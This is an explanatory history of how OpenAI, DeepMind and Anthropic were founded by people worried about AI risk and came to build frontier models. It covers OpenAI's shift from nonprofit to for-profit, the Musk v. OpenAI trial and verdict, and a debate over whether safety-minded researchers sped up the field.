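# How OpenAI and other safety-motivated organisations came to build frontier AI, 2015 to 2026: the decisions, the people and the competing accounts

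## The organisations, the sequence of events and the record

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. One of its founders' main reasons for starting it was fear of what advanced AI might do in the wrong hands. By the end of 2026 it was one of the few companies building the world's most powerful AI models, and was asking investors to value it at more than a trillion dollars. Former OpenAI staff founded its closest rival, Anthropic. Google's laboratory, DeepMind, also had founders who took seriously the chance that AI might end badly for humanity.

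People who thought AI was dangerous founded three of the leading AI organisations. Participants and later writers disagree about how this happened. Some say that OpenAI's leaders broke a promise, others that the cost of the work left them no choice. There is a separate dispute over whether the people who worried about AI sped up the development they feared or made it go better by taking part.

### Terms

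Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work, but companies define it differently. Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare three versions in *Pathways to AGI*. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Microsoft describes the common view of AGI as matching human performance at all tasks. A system could meet Google's definition but not the other two, and none of the companies specifies which human the system should be compared with.

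Money has also depended on how AGI is defined. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, under an agreement that gave Microsoft no benefit from AGI once OpenAI had built it. They point out that such a threshold may give both companies a reason to delay announcing AGI or to keep the definition vague. Checking the year and the speaker's employer helps in interpreting any prediction or announcement of AGI in this history.

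Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and by extension the chips that supply it. Scaling means improving a model by making it larger and training it on more data with more compute, rather than by finding a cleverer design. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. GPT-3, a text-writing model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, was a frontier model then but is far less capable than current ones. Scaling is expensive, which largely explains who can build frontier models.

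Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems, including very capable ones, do what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes systems able to do more, whatever their aims. The two overlap, since a method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. People who agree on the definitions still disagree about how to classify particular pieces of work.

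A nonprofit has no owners and cannot pay out profits, which makes it hard to raise money from investors. In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company, in which investors could earn a limited return while the nonprofit kept control. According to *Timeline of OpenAI*, a wiki page, investors could take out at most 100 times what they put in. A public benefit corporation has no such cap. It is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for getting that balance wrong. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business has been one since 2025.

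### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of the groups in this account. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He at first wanted to build a superhuman AI, then came to believe that anyone who did so without solving alignment would cause a catastrophe. MIRI has worked on alignment for most of its existence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and ran it until the university closed it in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought similar arguments to a much wider and wealthier audience.

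Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence. Legg and Marcus Hutter had already formally defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that AI was the number one risk to humanity this century.

OpenAI's first co-chairs were Sam Altman, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman, previously at the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever left Google to become research director. Altman has been chief executive since 2019, apart from a few days in 2023.

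Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, makes grants, mostly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Holden Karnofsky co-founded it and led it for years. Anthropic's best-known founders are Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. Anthropic's models are called Claude.

These circles overlapped from the start. *Timeline of OpenAI* lists Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano alongside Musk, Brockman and Sutskever at a dinner Altman arranged around July 2015 to discuss starting a laboratory. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI. Altman had also listed Moskovitz among five people who might govern the new organisation.

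### Chronology

- 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind.
- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- July 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- December 2015: OpenAI launches as a nonprofit.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy announces a $30 million grant to OpenAI.
- February 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- March 2019: OpenAI creates its capped-profit company.
- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI.
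- Mid-2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman and takes him back within days.
- October 2025: OpenAI converts its business into a public benefit corporation.
- May 2026: A jury rejects Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.
- November 2026: Anthropic lists its shares on the Nasdaq exchange.

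Anthropic is now a public company, and its IPO price valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). OpenAI is still private. It has moved its listing to the first half of 2027 and is having trouble filling a funding round at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

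### The evidence and its biases

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's first years comes from emails among Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, which are public because Musk sued. His lawyers filed some as exhibits, and OpenAI published others on its blog in March and December 2024 to defend itself. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both batches in date order. The emails are among the best evidence of what a founder was thinking on a given day, because nobody writing in 2015 knew what they might want to hide nine years later.

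The opposing sides chose which emails to publish, which limits what the collection can show. Each had a motive to publish whatever embarrassed the other, so the collection covers more than one friendly selection would. But neither had a reason to publish a message that hurt both sides or was useless to both. Musk is the sender or a recipient in every exchange from May 2015 to September 2016, so the collection lacks any emails the other three sent one another without him. It also lacks whatever they settled aloud; Brockman opens a note of 22 November 2015 by referring back to a phone call. The name of a critic who wrote to Musk in January 2016 is redacted, as are parts of a message Musk wrote that February about the state of AI research. Readers can rely on the emails for what people wrote, but should be cautious about drawing conclusions from what is missing.

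Sworn testimony has a different strength, because lying under oath is a crime and the other side's lawyer can use documents to challenge an answer. But the witnesses in Musk's case were recalling conversations up to eleven years old, after preparing with lawyers, and they answered only what the lawyers thought useful to ask. Much was also at stake, since Musk wanted $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*) and owns a competitor. An oath also doesn't help when the witness never had first-hand knowledge. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever conceded that much of his 2023 case against Altman had come from one colleague. The verdict is also a weaker guide to history than it looks, because jurors decide the legal questions that the judge puts to them, and a defendant can win on those while people still dispute who betrayed what.

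Three recent books rest largely on interviews. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on conversations with about 260 people, many of them current or former OpenAI staff, though the company declined to cooperate. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) is a biography of Altman, who did talk to her. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a biography of Hassabis, written with his help. A book is skewed whether or not its subject cooperates. When a company refuses, the reporter has to rely on people who will talk anyway, and those who quit unhappily tend to talk most. A subject who cooperates gets to explain his reasons at length. Hao's picture of OpenAI is harsher than Hagey's, probably in part because of who agreed to be interviewed, though the two also judge the same facts differently. Biography has a further bias because it puts one person at the centre of events, which makes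 it look as if little would have happened without that person. The most trustworthy passages are those in which a cooperative source comes out badly.

The participants have also given their own retrospective accounts in essays, interviews and, lately, documents for investors. Only they can say which options they considered and dropped, but they write knowing how things turned out, and most of them still have a stake in which account is believed. Oreskovic expected Anthropic's share sale to make its seven co-founders instant billionaires. On the web page for that sale, Anthropic describes itself as dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks. In the accompanying video, quoted in the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, Dario Amodei speaks of addressing the risks while having "a viable business at the same time". These statements are good evidence of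 how the company wants investors to see it in 2026, but much weaker evidence of why its co-founders left OpenAI.

Personal ties also make the accounts harder to assess. Karnofsky, whose organisation funded OpenAI in 2017, is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in 2025. The critics have stakes too, though less lucrative ones, because anyone who admits to having helped start a disastrous race is also claiming to have had a great deal of influence.

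Chronologies and news reports look like the safe option, and for most dates they are. The editors of *Timeline of OpenAI* are frank that well-documented events crowd out the rest. Still, their summary has OpenAI moving to a for-profit model in 2019 and then again in 2023, when only the first of those changes took place. They also describe the match of March 2016, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as the spur for alarmed emails inside OpenAI. Yet Musk's message about the "extreme mental stress" that DeepMind was causing him, with its call for higher pay offers, carries the date 22 February, sixteen days before the first game. (DeepMind had announced an earlier AlphaGo victory in January, which may have been on Musk's mind.)

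Discrepancies between news reports often have more mundane causes. Within two days, the Milwaukee Sun put the amount Anthropic raised at about $68.5 billion, Oreskovic at $79.4 billion and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) at $81.3 billion. The lowest figure is the offer price times the 825 million shares first planned, and the highest is the same price times the 980 million that Anthropic sold. Oreskovic's figure is probably the proceeds of the larger sale after fees.

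### A conflict over openness

What OpenAI's founders meant by "open" is a matter of interpretation. In their announcement of 11 December 2015 they said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later the critic whose name is blacked out wrote to Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger, citing an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to the other three, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

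*OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces an exchange in which Sutskever argued to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He was considering a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. If that could happen, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, then a laboratory that published everything would make it easy for anyone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

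The email is better evidence of the founders' private intentions than the announcement is. Sutskever was writing to colleagues he had no need to impress, and other messages support the same reading. In June 2015 Altman expected an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source, and in November he proposed a bylaw that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", which is consistent with Sutskever's remark about recruitment.

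The announcement is better evidence than Sutskever's email of what outsiders had reason to expect, because a researcher deciding whether to take a pay cut, or a donor deciding whether to give, had read the announcement but not the email. The reservation was not a closely guarded secret, however. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a fact checker at Wired, explaining that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later, and Musk approved the reply.

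OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, when Musk was accusing the company of abandoning openness, and his "Yup" was very useful to its lawyers. This gives no reason to doubt the text, but Musk may have written more on the subject, and his one-word reply may not mean that he agreed with every step of Sutskever's argument. Most likely, the founders meant what they said about openness but expected it to be temporary, and gave that expectation far less prominence when they were hiring.

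## Two accounts of why OpenAI's mission changed

The charity that Musk, Altman and others launched in 2015 has held 26% of OpenAI's business since October 2025, according to the law professors Murray and Andhov in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026). Microsoft, other investors and employees hold the rest. Musk and several campaign groups call this arrangement a broken promise, while OpenAI's leaders say it was necessary. Both accounts rest on several premises, some much better supported than others.

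### The broken-promise account

The full argument is that people gave OpenAI money and work because it promised to be a charity, that the promise was binding, and that OpenAI's leaders then moved value and control to investors although they could have done something else.

There is good documentary evidence of some kind of promise. In a brief seeking judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) quoted its December 2015 certificate of incorporation, which committed it to funding AI research and said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Musk gave $38 million in the early years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), though his lawyer has put the figure at about $45 million (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's tax filings show about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, so Musk probably supplied more than a quarter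 of the total. He maintained that he gave the money on two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's summary in a January 2026 ruling covered in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

Staff have a looser version of the same complaint. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay, which suggests that those who stayed had accepted less than they could have earned elsewhere. But many who were still there after 2019 could receive equity, so if the change of legal form broke a promise to them, it also paid them well.

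It is much harder to say whether the promise was legally binding. Musk had no written contract, and when Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had given tens of millions without one, his lawyer Marc Toberoff said the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust". Musk therefore relied on the law of charitable trusts, which requires anyone who accepts property for a specific charitable purpose to use it for that purpose, even without a contract.

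OpenAI's lawyers had two main answers. The first was that Musk had given up any legal interest in the money before OpenAI received it, because he had paid it to Y Combinator and to two donor-advised funds, which are charities that take ownership of a gift and let the donor only advise on where the money goes. This argument is about who may sue and has no bearing on whether OpenAI kept its word. The second, more fundamental answer was that a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, and that OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts recorded no restricted gifts.

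In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring and called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She added that if there was a trust, the balance of fairness would favour Musk because of the "foundational commitments" Altman and Brockman had made. In January 2026 she denied OpenAI's motion and sent the case to trial, according to her order on FindLaw, but that means only that she thought there was a real dispute for a trial to resolve.

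Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" since 2019, moving its employees and intellectual property into the company. They also said that OpenAI gave up on open source and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. OpenAI had also rewritten its certificate in April 2020, replacing a statement that it would seek to open source the technology with one that it would seek to "distribute it for the public benefit when applicable". The change supports the critics, though the original commitment was already qualified by "seek to" and "when applicable".

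Whether the charity ended up poorer is less clear. The critics themselves estimate that its 26% stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, more than a thousand times what donors gave. But under the 2019 arrangement, the nonprofit was to receive everything above the cap on investors' returns, which could have been worth far more than a 26% stake if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

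The premise that OpenAI had other options has the least evidence behind it. Musk named two in September 2017, when he told his co-founders to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". Four months later, Brockman was still telling him that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. These exchanges show that the leaders considered alternatives, but not that the alternatives would have worked.

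### What the campaigners want

Musk, who owns the competing company xAI, sued as a donor, saying that his co-founders had cheated him. The campaigners make a similar accusation for different reasons, and their case doesn't depend on whether anyone deceived Musk.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls it "a major loss for the public", the charity's intended beneficiary, and regrets the end of the cap on profits. Its main concern is who makes the final decisions on safety. Of the concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained, it most values the rule that directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they make safety and security decisions. The campaign now wants the nonprofit to use its remaining powers.

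*OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in October 2026, focuses more on conflicts of interest. It objects that almost the same people sit on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, and that OpenAI does business with firms in which its leaders have invested. One example is a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and another director held shares. The report says it was "never realistic" to expect such an organisation to put its mission ahead of profit. That is partly a complaint about the attorneys general, who agreed to the arrangement. The campaigners now want them to enforce it.

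### The necessity account

OpenAI's defence starts from the wording of its mission, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The mission names an outcome and does not mention a nonprofit, open source code or a limit on investors' returns, so on this account a change of legal form breaks no promise as long as it serves that outcome. OpenAI also argues that the outcome required more compute than donors would pay for, that all the founders, including Musk, had discussed a for-profit, and that the nonprofit stayed in control.

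The problem with the argument from wording is that OpenAI adopted the wording late, at least as a legal commitment. OpenAI says the founders discussed this mission before they incorporated, which may well be true, but the sentence entered the certificate only in April 2020, a year after the company was formed. The certificate that donors had in 2016 described funding research and distributing technology. The newer wording is also so broad that OpenAI's leaders could defend almost any corporate form as a way of serving it.

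The evidence on money is stronger, and some of the best of it comes from Musk. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), a blog post that reproduces emails and messages from the period, quotes him writing in December 2018 that "even raising several hundred million won't be enough" and that the work needed billions a year. He had left the board by then and was not yet in dispute with anyone about it. Fortune (2025), in an article on the charitable-trust claim, explains that Microsoft and other backers were unwilling to donate billions and wanted a return.

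But the necessity account depends on the premise that OpenAI could serve its mission only by building the most powerful models itself. A charity that studied safety or advised governments would have needed far less compute. Musk, though, was estimating OpenAI's chances of "being relevant to DeepMind/Google", and Sutskever had told him in July 2017 that OpenAI needed to have the best AI results every year. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers also said that it had restructured to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). Many of OpenAI's staff believed the premise, and it may be correct, but the cost of compute does not prove it.

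In November 2015, three weeks before the launch, Musk suggested an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit". In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit, he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation for the purpose. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that he gave on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. But when the negotiations failed, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying, since otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk seems to have been willing to accept a for-profit if he controlled it, and to have otherwise regarded it as a misuse of his gift.

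OpenAI's lawyers could fairly use these exchanges against Musk, but the exchanges are much less useful against anyone else. Other people gave about $95 million of the donations, and nothing in the emails suggests that those donors agreed to a for-profit.

OpenAI says the nonprofit governed the 2019 company. It says the nonprofit also remained in control after the 2025 restructuring, and points to the two attorneys general, who reviewed the plans for over a year and obtained terms confirming this. Murray and Andhov accept that the nonprofit is formally in control, but say that in practice OpenAI is "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder".

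The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may have needed billions of dollars and broken its word to get them. It may also have kept every legally enforceable promise but disappointed people who had good reason to expect something else.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. The new suit eventually contained 26 claims. The judge dismissed half of them, and in October 2025 Musk gave up the claim that the founders had made an implied contract. Four claims against OpenAI, including two for fraud, were due for trial in spring 2026. According to Good Morning America (2026), only the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else) reached the jury. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI to breach the trust.

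Musk changed his demands shortly before the trial. In January 2026 he told the court that he was seeking more than $100 billion for himself. His own expert testified that all the gains he had calculated for OpenAI had gone to the nonprofit, so the charity, which was the alleged victim, would have had to pay Musk. On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk asked instead for the money to go to the charity. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the 2025 restructuring and supervise OpenAI's future product releases and fundraising. Toberoff said that Musk was not "seeking a single dollar for himself" and that this had been the essence of the case all along. OpenAI (2026) responded by calling the change an ambush and pointed out that the judge had already ruled that Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf. The January filing makes Toberoff's description hard to accept,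 but the April demands are much closer to the remedy that the broken-promise account implies.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers divided the trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase, and gave the jury only an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. The proceedings began in late April and lasted three weeks. The nine jurors started deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May, and by 10:23 they had unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge immediately adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

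A statute of limitations requires people to sue within a fixed period, which usually starts when they learn of the wrong or should have learned of it. Devtake, a minor website and a weak source, gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. These dates fit periods of three and two years counted back from the August 2024 suit, and three years from the November 2024 amendment. The jurors therefore had to decide whether Musk had known enough before those dates. Altman sent him a draft announcement of the capped-profit company in March 2019, and OpenAI says Musk's only comment was to ask for a statement that he had no financial interest in it.

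This put Musk in an awkward position, because showing that OpenAI had obviously betrayed its purpose in 2019 would also show that he had waited too long. His lawyers therefore had reason to stress the 2023 Microsoft deal. The 2025 restructuring was more recent still, but Musk's own nonprofit expert had testified that he was concerned about "earlier" restructurings, not that one.

The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about timing. They made no finding on whether there was a charitable trust, whether anyone breached it or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unjustly. Murray and Andhov describe such a verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose". The verdict still provides a little evidence about the history, since the jurors evidently thought that Musk knew, or should have known, what was going on by 2021 or 2022. That counts against any version of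 the broken-promise account in which OpenAI hid the change from him, but has no bearing on a version in which OpenAI broke its promise openly.

Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", a question the jurors never answered. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", though the jurors didn't find that either.

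Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By early December 2026 there was no reliable report that he had filed the appeal. This may be because a party usually has to wait for a final judgment before appealing, and parts of the case are unfinished. Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator for Musk's antitrust claims and all other claims without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Those antitrust claims concern OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft. In July, Swift and Wilts (2026) doubted that they would get far, in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*.

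An appeal on the charity claims would also be difficult, as the judge suggested, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, the most likely result would be another trial, and whether OpenAI broke its promise would still be undecided.

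### Musk's motives

OpenAI's lawyers presented Musk as a frustrated rival, and they had plenty of evidence to cite. In 2017 he asked for a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the role of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman told him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year. In early 2025 he led an offer of about $97 billion for OpenAI. The company called the offer a sham in counterclaims that the judge allowed to go ahead, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

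I think the emails show fairly clearly that Musk wanted control. But whether OpenAI's leaders wronged a charity depends on what they promised and what they did with its assets, and a self-interested rival can be right about both. His motives are still a reason to distrust his memory of unrecorded conversations, and his willingness to run a for-profit makes it less likely that he donated on the terms he later described.

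The law leaves most enforcement of charities to public officials rather than to plaintiffs like Musk. In California, for instance, only a fellow director, enough of the members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director. This keeps out rivals with a grudge, but it also means that if the attorney general chooses to negotiate, as happened here, a court may never decide whether the charity kept its promise. Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals for this kind of enforcement.

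### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about how much weight a promise should carry when keeping it becomes expensive, and no evidence will settle that. The two accounts also disagree on matters of fact:

- What did donors and staff other than Musk understand OpenAI to have promised? The lawsuit produced a great deal of evidence about one donor and much less about the rest.
- How much could OpenAI have raised as a charity? Brockman reported in January 2018 that there was an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments", but he gave no figures for either.
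- Did OpenAI have to build frontier models in order to influence how AGI turned out?
- Did investors and recruits require the terms they got? OpenAI needed some way to pay its staff, but it doesn't follow that it needed to give Brockman a stake now worth $30 billion.
- Could the nonprofit overrule the company when it mattered? Its dismissal of Altman in 2023 didn't last a week. Yet Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified at the trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and had met no resistance.

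## Three accounts of what safety-minded researchers did to the field

Some researchers joined OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic because they were afraid of what AI might do, then helped make those companies' models as powerful as they are. Musk's lawsuit, which was about what a few executives promised and what they did with a charity's money, hardly touched on these researchers. They have argued, mostly among themselves, about whether they made AI safer or more dangerous.

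### The backfire account

Ben Hoffman made an early version of the charge in April 2017, soon after Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), he argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research was on the path to superintelligence. If it was, another strong laboratory gave DeepMind a reason to hurry, and publishing the results would bring in more competitors. If it wasn't, OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from groups such as MIRI, which were working directly on AI safety. Hoffman thought the research was probably not on that path. That now looks wrong, but his argument didn't depend on it. He couldn't explain why people who feared AI had funded OpenAI and gone to work there, and wrote that something "very puzzling" was going on.

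Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* (2026), he admits that when he looked again at an old post about the alignment community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, he found he had downvoted it, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

The community's informal plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Ngo says this was only a background consideration at first. It came to matter much more as people adopted the habits of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and began to justify each project by estimating the difference it would make.

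Karen Hao gives an example of this kind of estimate in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*. In 2013 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, calculated that a graduate could do forty times as much good by getting rich and giving money away as by working for a charity. The graduate's donations would pay for two workers at charities ten times as effective as the one the graduate would otherwise have joined, and so do twenty times as much good. MacAskill then doubled the figure by assuming that half of what the graduate achieved at the charity would have happened anyway. If he had assumed nine-tenths, the answer would have been two hundred, so the result depends heavily on a guess about what would have happened without the graduate, which nobody can observe.

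Predictions about AI involve many more such guesses. People who want to do a project can nearly always find a plausible future in which it helps, and Ngo thinks the arguments about overhangs show how far this went. An overhang is unused room for fast progress, such as a stock of cheap chips not yet used to train a large model. Some researchers argued for using up overhangs early, so that progress would be slower later, when the systems were more dangerous. Suppose a project takes away a year of preparation now but adds six months near the end. If time near the end is twice as valuable, because researchers can then study the systems that matter, the project did no harm on balance.

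Ngo answers that everyone applied this reasoning to a different input. One person thought it safe to speed up algorithms because something else would hold AI back, and others thought the same about investment or public awareness. If people find a reason to speed up every input, nothing is left to hold progress back. He also says that starting earlier lets people do more later. A reader objected that the argument is about the pace of progress at a given level of capability, not the date. The reader is right, but the problem of everyone using the same excuse remains. Even Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who defends much of the work Ngo criticises, wrote that the overhang arguments seem "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

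If people can justify almost anything, something other than the arguments must decide what they do. Ngo thinks it was often money, prestige and closeness to power, and says these were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Sarah Constantin had already written, in a 2017 comment on Hoffman's essay, that machine-learning researchers had an incentive to believe AI safety was much like their existing work, because they could then move between the two "with no cost to career capital". According to Hao, funding for AI safety linked to effective altruism also grew, passing $100 million in each of 2021 and 2022 after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years.

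None of this shows what motivated any particular person, and Ngo had to withdraw one claim about motive. He had written that Dario Amodei was unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describes how models improve predictably with size, data and compute. Readers replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo admitted that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's position as leader of the team.

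Colleagues might have caught bad reasoning if they had been willing to criticise it in public. Ngo looked for critical statements about OpenAI from Paul Christiano's years there and found only an endorsement of its safety team. He thinks this matters because outsiders trusted OpenAI without knowing that its most thoughtful employees would keep quiet. Some people did criticise OpenAI publicly. Scott Alexander worried in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that open research would let the most careless developer go first, and Hoffman published his essay while his friend Christiano was at OpenAI. A reader who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembered arguing with colleagues at the time about their safety rationales, but those arguments were private, which fits Ngo's description.

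Some of the silence that Ngo blames on the community's manners came from ordinary corporate caution. Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 commented on Ngo's essay that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism, and that changing this took months of internal lobbying.

Meanwhile, the word "alignment" came to cover a wider range of work. In what Ngo calls a very stylised version of the history, MIRI and Christiano began by working directly on how to control very capable systems. Christiano then went to OpenAI to do practical groundwork, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Amodei argued for larger models partly so that researchers doing such work would have something worth studying. People came to regard all of this as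 good for alignment, although each further step from the original problem made it harder to check whether the work helped solve it.

Others have described the same result without sharing Ngo's outlook. Hao writes that scaling laws, code generation and RLHF all began at OpenAI as safety projects. In The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an outsider to the community complains that alignment researchers are solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". A researcher who co-wrote *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, told Ngo's readers that scores on about half of the benchmarks tested were strongly and positively correlated with models' general ability. This correlation is good evidence that safety and capabilities work overlap, but not that safety researchers sped anything up.

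### Pessimization and Ngo's remedies

Ngo uses "pessimization" for the process by which people produce the opposite of their stated goals. He claims that people who tend to pessimise shouldn't have great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them to account. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because that would take "large-scale consequentialist reasoning which I can't do reliably".

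Several readers said that the word "pessimise" needs a baseline. One thought that pessimising a goal naturally means leaving it worse off than if you had done nothing. The safety community has probably not done that to alignment as a whole, since people would presumably know less about controlling today's models if the community had never existed. Another reader preferred to compare what the community did with what it could easily have done, such as staying out of the AI companies. That comparison makes the charge more plausible but also much weaker. By the same standard, effective altruists would have pessimised animal welfare, because some of them chose to work on other causes.

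The word also fits poorly with Ngo's modesty about outcomes, because nobody can show that a person got the opposite of what they wanted without some view of what would otherwise have happened. In the comments, he moved to a claim that avoids this problem. He wrote that the community had produced a "discrediting amount of rationalizations", so nobody should rely on its judgement about what would have happened otherwise. This claim is about how people reasoned, and historians can test it, for example by checking whether someone changed course when their stated reason no longer held.

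Ngo's remedies are mostly habits for individuals. He wants people to treat arguments about marginal impact with the suspicion they would show an investor who says the market is a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. They should also make choices as if for many people, partly because colleagues will copy them, which would make them less willing to join a company they thought unethical to reduce the harm it does. Ngo thinks people should say publicly what their decisions depend on, and admit it when those beliefs turn out to be false or explain why they no longer matter. Sometimes they should give up money, prestige or power, as MIRI did when it made its research secret by default. He would also stop using "alignment research" as a rallying cry and instead promote work that aims at deep scientific understanding and comes from people of high integrity.

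Choosing on behalf of others settles less than he hopes. One reader imagined a world in which everyone who worried about AI had refused to build it. Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on more slowly, with nobody inside who cared about extinction, and the reader preferred the actual world. Others doubted that many people could keep holding back when, as the researcher Jan Kulveit said, they get almost no credit for steps they don't take.

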